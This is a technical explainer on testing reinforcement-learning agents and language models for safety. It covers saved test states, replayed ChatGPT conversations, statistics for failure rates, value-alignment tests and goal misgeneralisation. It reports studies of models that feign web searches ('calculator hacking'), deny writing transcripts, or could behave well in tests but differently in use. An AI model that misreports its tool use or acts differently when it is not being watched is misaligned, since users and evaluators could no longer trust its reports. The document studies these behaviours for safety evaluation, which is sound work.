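A state saved during a real run is certainly possible, but a tester who edits it may make it impossible, because the new value can contradict another. For example, a car at 5 metres with a speed of 3 must have been at 8 metres one step earlier. If the car simulator also stores the previous distance, and that distance is not 8 metres, no run could produce the state.

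A saved state may include the state of the simulator's random number generator. Every run from that state then gets the same random draws, so ten runs of a deterministic agent will be identical and should count as one test. Setting a different random seed after each load prevents this.

When another policy acts first, every test state comes from a real run, but the results depend heavily on which policy is used. In the experiments by Lan and colleagues, SAC agents failed from 34% of the humanoid states reached by agents trained with TD3, another common method, and from 84% of those reached by SA-PPO agents, which are trained to handle disturbed observations. The TD3 and SA-PPO agents failed less than 1% of the time when they continued from their own states. A chart of the states that six humanoid agents visited showed almost no overlap, even between agents trained with the same method. It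 therefore seems best to use several policies to reach the test states and report the results for each one separately.

### Agents with a memory

An agent with a memory bases its actions on more than the latest observation. If oₜ is what the agent observes at step t and mₜ is its memory, then

mₜ = f(mₜ₋₁, oₜ) and aₜ = π(mₜ)

where f updates the memory and π chooses the action. The test state is then the pair (sₜ, mₜ), and the tester has to set both parts.

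Suppose the car's agent sees only the distance and works out its speed from the last two readings. In (5,3), those readings should be 8 and 5, so the agent can tell that it is moving at 3 metres per second and must brake. If the tester loads the state but fills the memory with two copies of the current reading, the car seems to be parked. Accelerating would be safe for a parked car, but here it leads to (2,3), where the car can no longer stop, so a careful agent fails the test because of the tester's mistake.

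When replaying a recording, the tester can build up the agent's memory by passing every recorded observation through its network and ignoring the actions it proposes. The agent's history is then accurate, but its own choices would not have produced it. If the agent fails, the reason may be that it can't take over from someone else, and it might not fail in the same place after driving there itself.

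Clearing the agent's memory can make a test impossible to pass. In the maze that Suau and colleagues used, an agent that starts halfway through with an empty memory doesn't know the colour of the signal, so it can only guess the exit. If both colours are equally likely, no policy succeeds more than half the time. Any estimate of the best achievable safety must therefore account for what the agent could know. Starting with an empty memory makes sense when the agent could restart at that point in real use.

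### Conversations as test states

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The test state for such a model is a transcript of the messages so far and, if the model uses tools, its commands and their results. The tester can cut off a conversation at any point and have a different model continue it.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used real ChatGPT conversations to test a new model at OpenAI. They picked user messages at random from conversations with an earlier model, kept each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of tools.

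The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The new model wrote only one reply per conversation, so the method can miss problems that develop as the user and the model respond to each other.

After each release, the team compared the predicted rates with those in real use. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The team had also revised the GPT-5.4 predictions after the release, though before anyone in the study had looked at the outcomes.

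The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors. They let GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations and compared the results with real use, which isolated the effect of the test environment. Then they let it continue GPT-5.2's conversations, which isolated the effect of starting from another model's. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which they have since corrected.

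For a model that uses tools, the test state also includes files and websites outside the transcript. The tester often can't restore them, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, another language model imitated the tools. This second model could consult the original run, the code as it was at the time, earlier tool responses and read-only network services.

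A judge based on GPT-5.4 tested the simulation's realism by trying to pick the real continuation from a pair, one real and one simulated. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the extra information, that rate was only 11.6%. GPT-5.4 also imitated the tools, so a different judge might notice differences that this one missed.

Testers outside a company rarely have access to its conversations, so the team repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

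### When a model notices that earlier turns are not its own

A model that recognises a transcript as artificial may behave differently than it would in real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as evaluations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. But GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations, so the result doesn't show whether it would notice turns written by another model.

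In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect text that someone else has inserted in their name. They collected everyday questions on which a model always gave the same answer, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. They then inserted text arguing for the other answer and asked the model whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never reported an insertion when there was none. With the most effective prompts, it detected 95% of the insertions placed in its reasoning.

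The model also often returned to its usual answer without reporting that the text was foreign. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether it reported the insertion, while an opinion it didn't share mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. The tester therefore has to measure both behaviors.

Another experiment tested whether the model would continue seriously harmful actions when given transcripts of an AI agent already partway through them. For 88% of these transcripts, Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written them, so a refusal to continue may not show what it would do after starting such actions itself. However, the team had no transcripts in which the model had behaved this way, so they couldn't measure how often it would have denied writing its own.

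A model may deny producing text without having recognised it as foreign. On programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 also denied producing most of its own successful runs. In other tests, the software left hidden tags in GPT-5.2's messages. Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a clue, and removing them substantially changed the results. Testers should therefore check the exact text the model receives.

When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue a conversation with a replaced turn, the models almost never commented on it. The replaced turn may still affect what they write. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions,

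H = −Σ pᵥ log pᵥ

where pᵥ is the probability that the next piece of text is v. Entropy is high when the model considers many continuations likely. In models trained to act as assistants, it was three to four times lower when they were continuing their own text than when the text came from elsewhere. The effect was almost absent in the smallest models and grew with size. A foreign transcript may therefore make unlikely continuations more common, which could change the failure rate in either direction.

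### Choosing the test length

The test has to run long enough for the agent to crash by its own route, which may be longer than the shortest one. From (8,0), a car that always accelerates crashes on the fourth step, while the example agent, which brakes when the distance is 4 or less and otherwise accelerates, crashes on the fifth. A three-step test reveals two of this agent's seven bugs, a four-step test reveals five, and a five-step test reveals all seven.

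A longer test also includes more failures unrelated to the test state. If every step has an unavoidable 0.5% risk of a crash, 18% of 40-step tests fail for that reason alone. Recording the step at which each failure happens lets the tester work out the results for any shorter length without rerunning the tests.

Lan and colleagues took each test state from another agent's run, early enough that the other agent had continued from there for the full length of the test. This shows that an agent could pass the test at that length. If the environment and the agent are both deterministic and the agent has no memory, the tester can also stop the run as soon as a state occurs a second time, because everything after that will repeat.

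### How many runs are enough

If nothing in the agent or the environment is random, one run from each state is enough. Otherwise, the tester has to estimate a failure rate. When all n independent runs pass, the upper limit on the failure rate, at one-sided 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Ten passes in a row are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 runs without a failure. A tester who wants to allow for one failure has to plan 473 runs from the start.

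When some runs fail, a Wilson interval gives a range of plausible failure rates. Wang and colleagues use such intervals for their main results. If p is the share of runs that failed, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The table shows how the interval narrows when the observed rate stays at 10%.

| Failures | Runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
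| 1 | 10 | 2% to 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 6% to 17% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 8% to 12% |

Comparing two agents' failure rates can take hundreds of runs. If one agent fails 10% of the time and the other 20%, the tester needs about 200 runs of each for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

Repeating a test in the same state doesn't replace testing in more states. Suppose an agent always fails in 5% of the states and never in the rest. Ten runs from each of 30 randomly chosen states make 300 runs, but there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 states is a failing one. With one run from each of 300 randomly chosen states, the chance of missing the problem is practically zero.

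### From a suite's failure rate to a deployment rate

The tester chooses how many hard and easy states a suite contains, so the suite's failure rate is a poor estimate of how often the agent will fail in use. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. According to Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 21% of the harassment prompts, but only 0.06% of its replies in real use contained harassment. It gave no unsafe replies to the extremism prompts, yet the rate in real use was 4.6 per 100,000.

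The failure rate in tests and the rate in real use can even move in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the failure rate on test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000.

To estimate a deployment rate, the tester weights the result for each kind of state by how often that kind occurs. Suppose every trip includes exactly one hard or one ordinary state, and a share w of trips includes a hard one. If the agent fails with probability h in hard states and o in ordinary ones, its failure rate per trip is

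w·h + (1 − w)·o

The table applies this to two imaginary agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate in hard states | 40% | 10% |
| Failure rate in ordinary states | 0.1% | 1% |
| Failure rate in a suite with equal numbers of both | 20% | 5.5% |
| Failure rate per trip if 1% of trips include a hard state | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Agent A fails almost four times as often as agent B in the test suite, but less than half as often in use. Agent A would be more dangerous than agent B only if hard states occurred in more than 2.9% of trips.

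This calculation requires accurate failure rates for ordinary states, which a suite of hard tests doesn't provide. If an agent passes 50 ordinary tests, its failure rate in ordinary states could still be as high as 5.8%, and that uncertainty would outweigh everything learned from the hard tests. The estimate is most precise when the number of runs for each kind of state is proportional to the state's frequency multiplied by √(f(1 − f)), where f is the failure rate there. About 86% of the runs should start in ordinary states for agent A and about 97% for agent B, a very different mix from that of a suite designed to find faults.

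The weights also depend on the agent, because a cautious driver gets into hard situations less often than a reckless one. Records of an earlier agent may therefore give the wrong weights for a new one. Conditions also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although updates to the system may explain part of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations.

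Even a random sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Williams and colleagues propose including more risky conversations and then weighting the results to correct for this. Weighting can't help with situations that are missing from the old conversations, such as those created by a new tool.

### Using the same tests after retraining

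After developers retrain an agent on the tests it failed, as in the repair of the Super Mario Bros. agents, passing those tests may only show that the agent has learned the right response in those states.

Suppose a tester finds that the example agent crashes from (10,1), and the developer teaches it to brake in (5,3), where the fault occurred. The agent now passes the original test. It also passes from (5,3), (8,2) and (8,3), because the same fault caused its crashes from those states. It still crashes from (5,2), (7,1) and (8,0) because of a different decision.

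Holding back a few random states for testing may not be enough. In the example, if the developer trains on the run from (10,1) and keeps (8,2) for testing, the test is not independent of the training, because that run passes through (8,2). New test states should therefore come from separate runs. The old tests remain useful for checking whether later training undoes the repair.

Choosing between agents based on their test results causes a similar problem even without retraining. Suppose a developer saves 50 versions of an agent, each of which fails 10% of the time, and tests each one 20 times. The chance that at least one version passes all 20 tests is 99.8%. That version's perfect score would be due to luck, so a developer who picks it would need new tests to estimate its real failure rate.

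## What the results show about the safety objective the agent has learned

A confirmed bug shows that another policy would have been safer, but not why the agent did worse. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* aims to learn about an agent's safety objective, yet it describes its interval tests as showing "how well the RL agent escapes safety-critical situations", which depends partly on the agent's skill. For example, a car may hit a wall because the agent accepts crashes or because it is bad at stopping.

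### Three explanations of a failure

The example agent, which brakes only when the distance is 4 or less, crashes from (5,2), although braking there would have prevented the crash. At least three explanations fit:

- The agent values an early arrival more than avoiding the wall.
- The agent avoids something that usually coincides with danger. The road might always have had a line painted 4 metres from the wall, and the agent might brake only once it reaches the line.
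- The agent is trying to avoid the wall but lacks the skill. It decides when to brake from the distance alone and ignores its speed.

Repeating the test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the agent would accelerate under all of them. The tester has to change something that would affect the agent's behavior under only one of them. Suppose the agent can see whether it still earns a bonus for arriving early, and has learned in training what this means. The table shows what it would do in (5,2) after each of two changes.

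| Explanation | The bonus has expired | The line is 6 metres from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| It values an early arrival more than safety | Brakes | Accelerates |
| It brakes for the line | Accelerates | Brakes |
| It misjudges when to brake | Accelerates | Accelerates |

The two changes together separate every pair. Neither affects how the car moves, so a crash from (5,2) is still avoidable.

The last explanation is supported only by ruling out the others, so it would help to test the agent's skill directly, for example by rewarding it for parking 4 metres from the wall. From (5,2), the agent would have to brake twice, which would also have prevented the crash. If it parks correctly, lack of skill doesn't explain its crash in the original test. If it doesn't, the result is less clear, because the agent may not have understood the new task.

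In Super Mario Bros., agents with a high reward usually failed less often. Differences in skill explain this pattern better than a deliberate trade of safety for reward, but any particular agent could still be making that trade.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines an agent's goal as misgeneralised if the agent is capable of achieving the intended goal in the test setting but its behaviour fits some other goal. Whether a failure comes from a lack of skill or a wrong goal also affects how to fix it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a better model of the environment can reduce failures of skill but worsen those caused by a wrong goal, because the agent plans more competently towards that goal. For example, an agent that brakes for the line would learn to stop more precisely in the wrong place.

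### Moving the painted line

Two agents can pass and fail the same tests for different reasons. The distance agent brakes when the wall is 4 metres away or less, while the line agent brakes once it reaches the line. As long as the line is 4 metres from the wall, they choose the same action in all 44 states.

| Tests | Position of the line | Failures of the distance agent | Failures of the line agent |
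|---|---|---|---|
| 8 states on the fast reference trajectory | 4 metres from the wall | 0 | 0 |
| All 40 recoverable states | 4 metres | 7 | 7 |
| 8 states on the fast reference trajectory | 2 metres | 0 | 4 |
| All 40 recoverable states | 2 metres | 7 | 27 |
| All 40 recoverable states | 6 metres | 7 | 0 |

Adding more distances and speeds doesn't help distinguish the agents while the line stays in place, but once it moves, even the eight states on the reference trajectory are enough. The recorded actions still stop the car, so the trajectory proves that each failure was avoidable. A tester can look for a wrong objective by changing features of the scene that don't affect the danger, without leaving the reference trajectory.

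The direction of the change also affects whether crashes reveal the problem. With the line 6 metres from the wall, the line agent never fails a fair test and looks safer than the distance agent, so a tester who only looks for new crashes would miss the problem. It is better to compare the agent's actions before and after the change.

### A driver's test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, look for the shortest set of questions that separates agents with the right values from all others. They compare it to a driver's test, because one fixed test should work for any agent. An agent is aligned, in their sense, if its policy is optimal under the human's reward. If V\*(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s and Vπ(s) is what the agent achieves, both measured by the human's reward, the condition is

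V\*(s) − Vπ(s) ≤ ε for every state s

where ε is the shortfall the human will accept. Exact alignment means that ε is 0. The condition covers the whole task, so an agent that is too cautious fails it as well.

The simplest case assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of *features*, numbers that describe what happens, such as seconds spent or crashes. Let Φ(s, a) be the expected discounted total of each feature if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the human's optimal policy. If a is optimal for the human and b is not, an agent with reward weights w shares this preference when

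w · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

where the dot means multiplying each feature difference by its weight and adding the results. The tester writes one such inequality for every pair of an optimal and a suboptimal action in each state. Brown and colleagues prove that an agent whose weights satisfy all of them is exactly aligned.

### The inequalities with two features

Suppose the features are a trip's duration in seconds and its number of crashes, with weights w₁ and w₂. The human's weights are −1 per second and −25 per crash. In each of four situations on an icy road, the car can slow down or keep its speed. The example leaves out discounting for simplicity.

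| Situation | Extra seconds if the car slows down | Reduction in crash probability | Better action for the human | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.5 | Slow down | 4w₁ − 0.5w₂ > 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.1 | Slow down | 2w₁ − 0.1w₂ > 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.1 | Keep speed | −3w₁ + 0.1w₂ > 0 |
| D | 5 | 0.05 | Keep speed | −5w₁ + 0.05w₂ > 0 |

In B, the agent loses 2 points by slowing down but saves 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points on average, so slowing down is worth it. In C, it loses 3 points for the same reduction in risk, so slowing down is not worth it.

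Adding the inequalities for B and C gives −w₁ > 0, so the agent's objective must penalize delay. B then requires it to penalize a crash more than 20 seconds of delay, and C requires it to penalize a crash less than 30 seconds of delay. A and D set looser limits, a minimum of 8 seconds and a maximum of 100, so the driver's test needs only B and C.

In larger problems, a computer finds redundant inequalities by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It sets one inequality aside and checks whether any weights that satisfy the others could violate it. If none could, it drops that inequality.

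An agent with weights −1 and −10 chooses correctly in A, C and D but hurries in B. A tester who checked only situation A, which is obviously dangerous, would miss this. An agent with weights −1 and −40 fails only in C, where it slows down unnecessarily. No pass-or-fail safety test would catch that mistake, because the agent is being too cautious.

The inequalities are strict so that an agent with both weights at zero fails, because every left-hand side is then 0. Such an agent is indifferent between actions and might choose the right ones by chance, but its reward gives it no reason to keep doing so.

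### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it always acts optimally for some reward function. This assumption is why a few answers can predict its behaviour in many states. But a trained agent may be inconsistent, braking well at one speed and poorly at another, in which case no single set of reward weights describes everything it does.

The human and the agent must also use the same features, and the tester needs to know the human's reward and the environment to calculate Φ. Requiring the same features is a serious obstacle when the tester suspects that the agent has learned the wrong objective. The line agent responds to paint, which is not one of the two features above, so these inequalities don't describe its values. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that a neural network can learn them, and that some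 robots can detect when their features don't explain a person's input and request new ones. That helps if someone notices the mismatch, but the line agent's behavior doesn't reveal it while the line stays in place.

Finally, the tester has to get information about the agent's values. With k features, the possibilities are:

- Read the agent's weights directly, which takes one query.
- Ask for its reward in at most k states and solve for the weights.
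- Ask for its value estimates, which takes at most k(d + 1) queries if an action has at most d possible outcomes.
- Ask which of two trajectories it prefers. The number of random comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the required accuracy.

Most trained policies have no explicit reward weights to read, so the first two options are mainly of theoretical interest. Passing the test proves alignment, but a failed inequality doesn't always prove misalignment.

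Brown and colleagues illustrate trajectory questions with a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without entering water. Two questions are enough, one to check that the agent would rather reach the goal than keep walking, and one to check that it would rather walk further than enter the water.

The researchers also tried the method in a driving simulation where a program had to infer the tester's reward from preferences. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every reward function correctly, and one of them had six questions. In a pilot study using the researchers' own preferences, the highest accuracy was 72%. To decide which reward functions were truly aligned in the pilot, they checked whether the best trajectory under each one looked reasonable. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores states that a reasonable driver rarely reaches.

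### When the tester sees only actions

If a tester knows nothing about an agent's policy except the actions they observe, no finite number of observations can prove exact alignment. An agent that chooses at random between a right and a wrong action has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the right one ten times in a row. A longer run of right actions is less likely but never impossible. If the tester knows the agent is deterministic, one observation per state is enough, but they would need to check every state.

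Brown and colleagues tested three shortcuts that select states and check whether the agent's action in those states is optimal for the human. An aligned agent should pass all three checks, but a misaligned agent can also pass any of them.

- The critical-state method asks about every state where the best action is much better than the average one. It asks many redundant questions, and their number grows with the size of the grid even when the reward stays equally simple.
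- Another method takes states from the trajectories that would best teach the human's reward to a learner. It was almost perfectly accurate but needed more questions than the inequality-based method.
- The inequality-based method asks only about states behind the non-redundant inequalities. It needed few questions but passed more misaligned agents than the teaching method.

Critical states resemble the boundary states of the 2022 paper. These results suggest that a suite of boundary states can contain many tests of the same preference while missing another entirely.

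Brown and colleagues prove that a tester who can build new environments needs only two to verify that a rational agent is approximately aligned in every environment with the same states and reward. They first rescale the human's reward so that the worst state has value 0 and the best has value 1. In each remaining state, the agent can stay where it is or take a gamble that leads to the best state with probability α and otherwise to the worst.

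For a state worth 0.6, the first environment might set α to 0.55, so the agent should stay. The second might set it to 0.65, so the agent should gamble. If the agent does both, it values the state between 0.55 and 0.65. The tester checks every state this way. With a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.05 per state limits the loss in total reward to 1, out of a maximum of 10.

The test is longer than "two queries" suggests, because each query requires a complete policy. For 44 states, that means 84 decisions. The agent also has to understand the new transition probabilities and act optimally under them. A network that has only learned to drive a car on one road can't do this.

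### Agents that kept their skill but pursued the wrong target

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation use a simpler version of the same idea. The experimenter builds states in which two objectives that coincided in training require different actions.

The best-known examples come from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

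An agent could also have missed the coin because it died or got stuck, so the team counted those cases separately as failures of skill. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would touch it by accident. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

After this test, the agent could still have been following one of several objectives, such as moving right or reaching the wall at the end. To distinguish between these two, the team made the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through.

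The agent's value estimates suggested a different objective. They were highest just before the wall and hardly changed when the coin was visible. Apparently, the part of the network that predicts reward had learned to value the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. Reading an agent's value estimates is therefore not enough to determine the objective its actions pursue.

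In another experiment, the team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. The training reward had not established whether colour or shape mattered. The test therefore has no clearly correct answer, but it shows which feature the agent follows.

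The team also tried to distinguish agents that had learned the wrong goal from agents that lacked skill. They compared how likely an agent's trajectory was if it was pursuing some goal with how likely it was if the agent was following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the old goal position was goal-directed, compared with 7% for one that got stuck when it started somewhere new. They note that the calculation quickly becomes infeasible as environments get larger.

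These experiments measured success at a task, not compliance with a safety rule. The same design can be applied directly to safety rules, as the painted line example shows, but the results don't establish how often agents learn a false substitute for safety.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the coin experiment to explain how an AI system can acquire the wrong goal. Research since that experiment has studied when this happens and how to prevent it.

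*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue a substitute goal perfectly there and still do badly on the true one. If these levels make up a share α of training and the total reward per level lies between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If training stops improving an agent once it is within ε of the best possible reward, and α is no larger than ε, the agent can keep the wrong goal.

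The team trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in the corner of a maze. With ordinary training on randomly selected levels, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of them. When a dish marked the cheese's usual location instead, separating the cheese from the dish in 1% of the levels was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't apply to every environment.

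They then trained agents on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. If the reward is 1 for staying safe and 0 otherwise, the regret from a state is B(s) − Bπ(s), the best achievable safety minus the agent's own. It is positive exactly when the state is a bug and 0 when the state is unrecoverable, so searching for high regret avoids tests that no agent could pass, without needing a reference trajectory.

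This training usually prevented the wrong goal at lower values of α. The most advanced version, which was given the best possible reward for each level, worked in all three mazes even when only 1 in 100,000 of the original levels was distinguishing. A more practical version, which estimated that reward from the agent's highest score so far, did worse than ordinary training in a maze with keys and chests. High scores are hard to reach by chance in that maze's distinguishing levels, so the estimate can make a solvable level look unsolvable. Testers face the same problem when they assume a failure was unavoidable because they haven't confirmed that it's a bug.

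For one maze, the researchers also tested agents on 122 levels that differed only in the position of the cheese. They then mapped where each agent did and didn't find the cheese. A safety tester could make a similar map by moving the painted line one metre at a time.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applied such tests to a language model moving through a grid. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door. The key still influenced its choices when the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, and when they offered two equally short paths with a key on only one. A count of failures would miss this kind of bias when the agent still completes the task, but a choice between equally good paths can reveal it.

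### Many objectives fit the same actions

Langosco and colleagues draw on a distinction by Amin and Singh (2016) between two reasons why behaviour doesn't identify a reward function. The first is that some reward functions produce the same choices in every possible situation, which is harmless. For example, doubling weights of −1 and −25 to −2 and −50 changes none of the agent's choices. The second is that two reward functions can agree in all the states tested so far and differ elsewhere, as those of the distance agent and the line agent do. A new test can remove this ambiguity for a particular pair of objectives, but never for all of them.

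Even for the small car, if a tester knows a deterministic agent's action in the 12 boundary states, the other 32 states still allow 3³² policies, almost 2 quadrillion. Each of these policies is optimal for at least one reward function, such as one that gives a point whenever the agent takes the action the policy prescribes.

On the dry road, the tester can still prove that an agent is safe without knowing its objective, by checking that it brakes in all 12 boundary states.

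That proof covers only the features in the model. For example, an agent might learn to brake whenever it has passed a line painted 10 metres from the wall. It would brake in all 44 states, and 12 lookups would prove it safe. If someone then repainted the line 2 metres from the wall, the agent would crash from (10,0). The learned objective matters because it determines what the agent does when something outside the model changes.

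*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent's alignment as a hidden hypothesis that determines its actions after every possible history. In this model, the actions can also depend on other information available to the agent. If the agent can tell from that information that it is being tested, it may behave as intended in every test but act differently in use.

Training on correct feedback doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) considers training in which two goals reward the same behaviour. If the training method doesn't favour one equally capable agent over another, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In the paper's example, an engineer judges whether pieces of code are correct, and an agent learns to predict the answers. If the engineer makes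 no mistakes, an agent that says whether the code is correct gets the same feedback as one that says what the engineer would think.

If a simulator's crash detector misses light scrapes, an agent may learn to avoid only the crashes the detector registers, and tests that use the same detector will pass the agent. A second, independent detector would reveal the scrapes.

The theorem shows that a wrong goal is possible, but not that it is likely. It applies to methods that depend only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future work could use feedback from interpretability methods, which examine what happens inside a network. The conflicting value estimates in CoinRun are a reason to check evidence from these methods against the agent's actions.

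### What each kind of test can rule out

Passing a test is evidence against an explanation of the agent's behavior only if that explanation predicts that the agent will fail. The table uses this rule to compare three kinds of test, assuming the environment and agent are deterministic.

| Test states | What passing them rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| On the reference trajectory, in the usual scene | The agent crashes when it takes over at these points on the route | It crashes elsewhere, or relies on a cue that is always present on this route |
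| Off the reference trajectory, in the usual scene | The agent crashes in these less familiar states | It relies on a cue that is present throughout the environment |
| In scenes built to separate two objectives | The agent follows the rival objective in the way the tester predicted | It follows another objective that the tester didn't consider |

An avoidable failure on or off the reference trajectory shows that the agent's policy could be safer, but is consistent with all three explanations. Lack of skill is more plausible when the failure occurs in an unfamiliar state, especially if the agent always started training in the same place. A failure that appears only when the line moves is much stronger evidence that the agent relies on the line. But the new scene might also have confused the agent, so the tester should move the line in both directions and make an equally visible change elsewhere,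 such as repainting the kerb.
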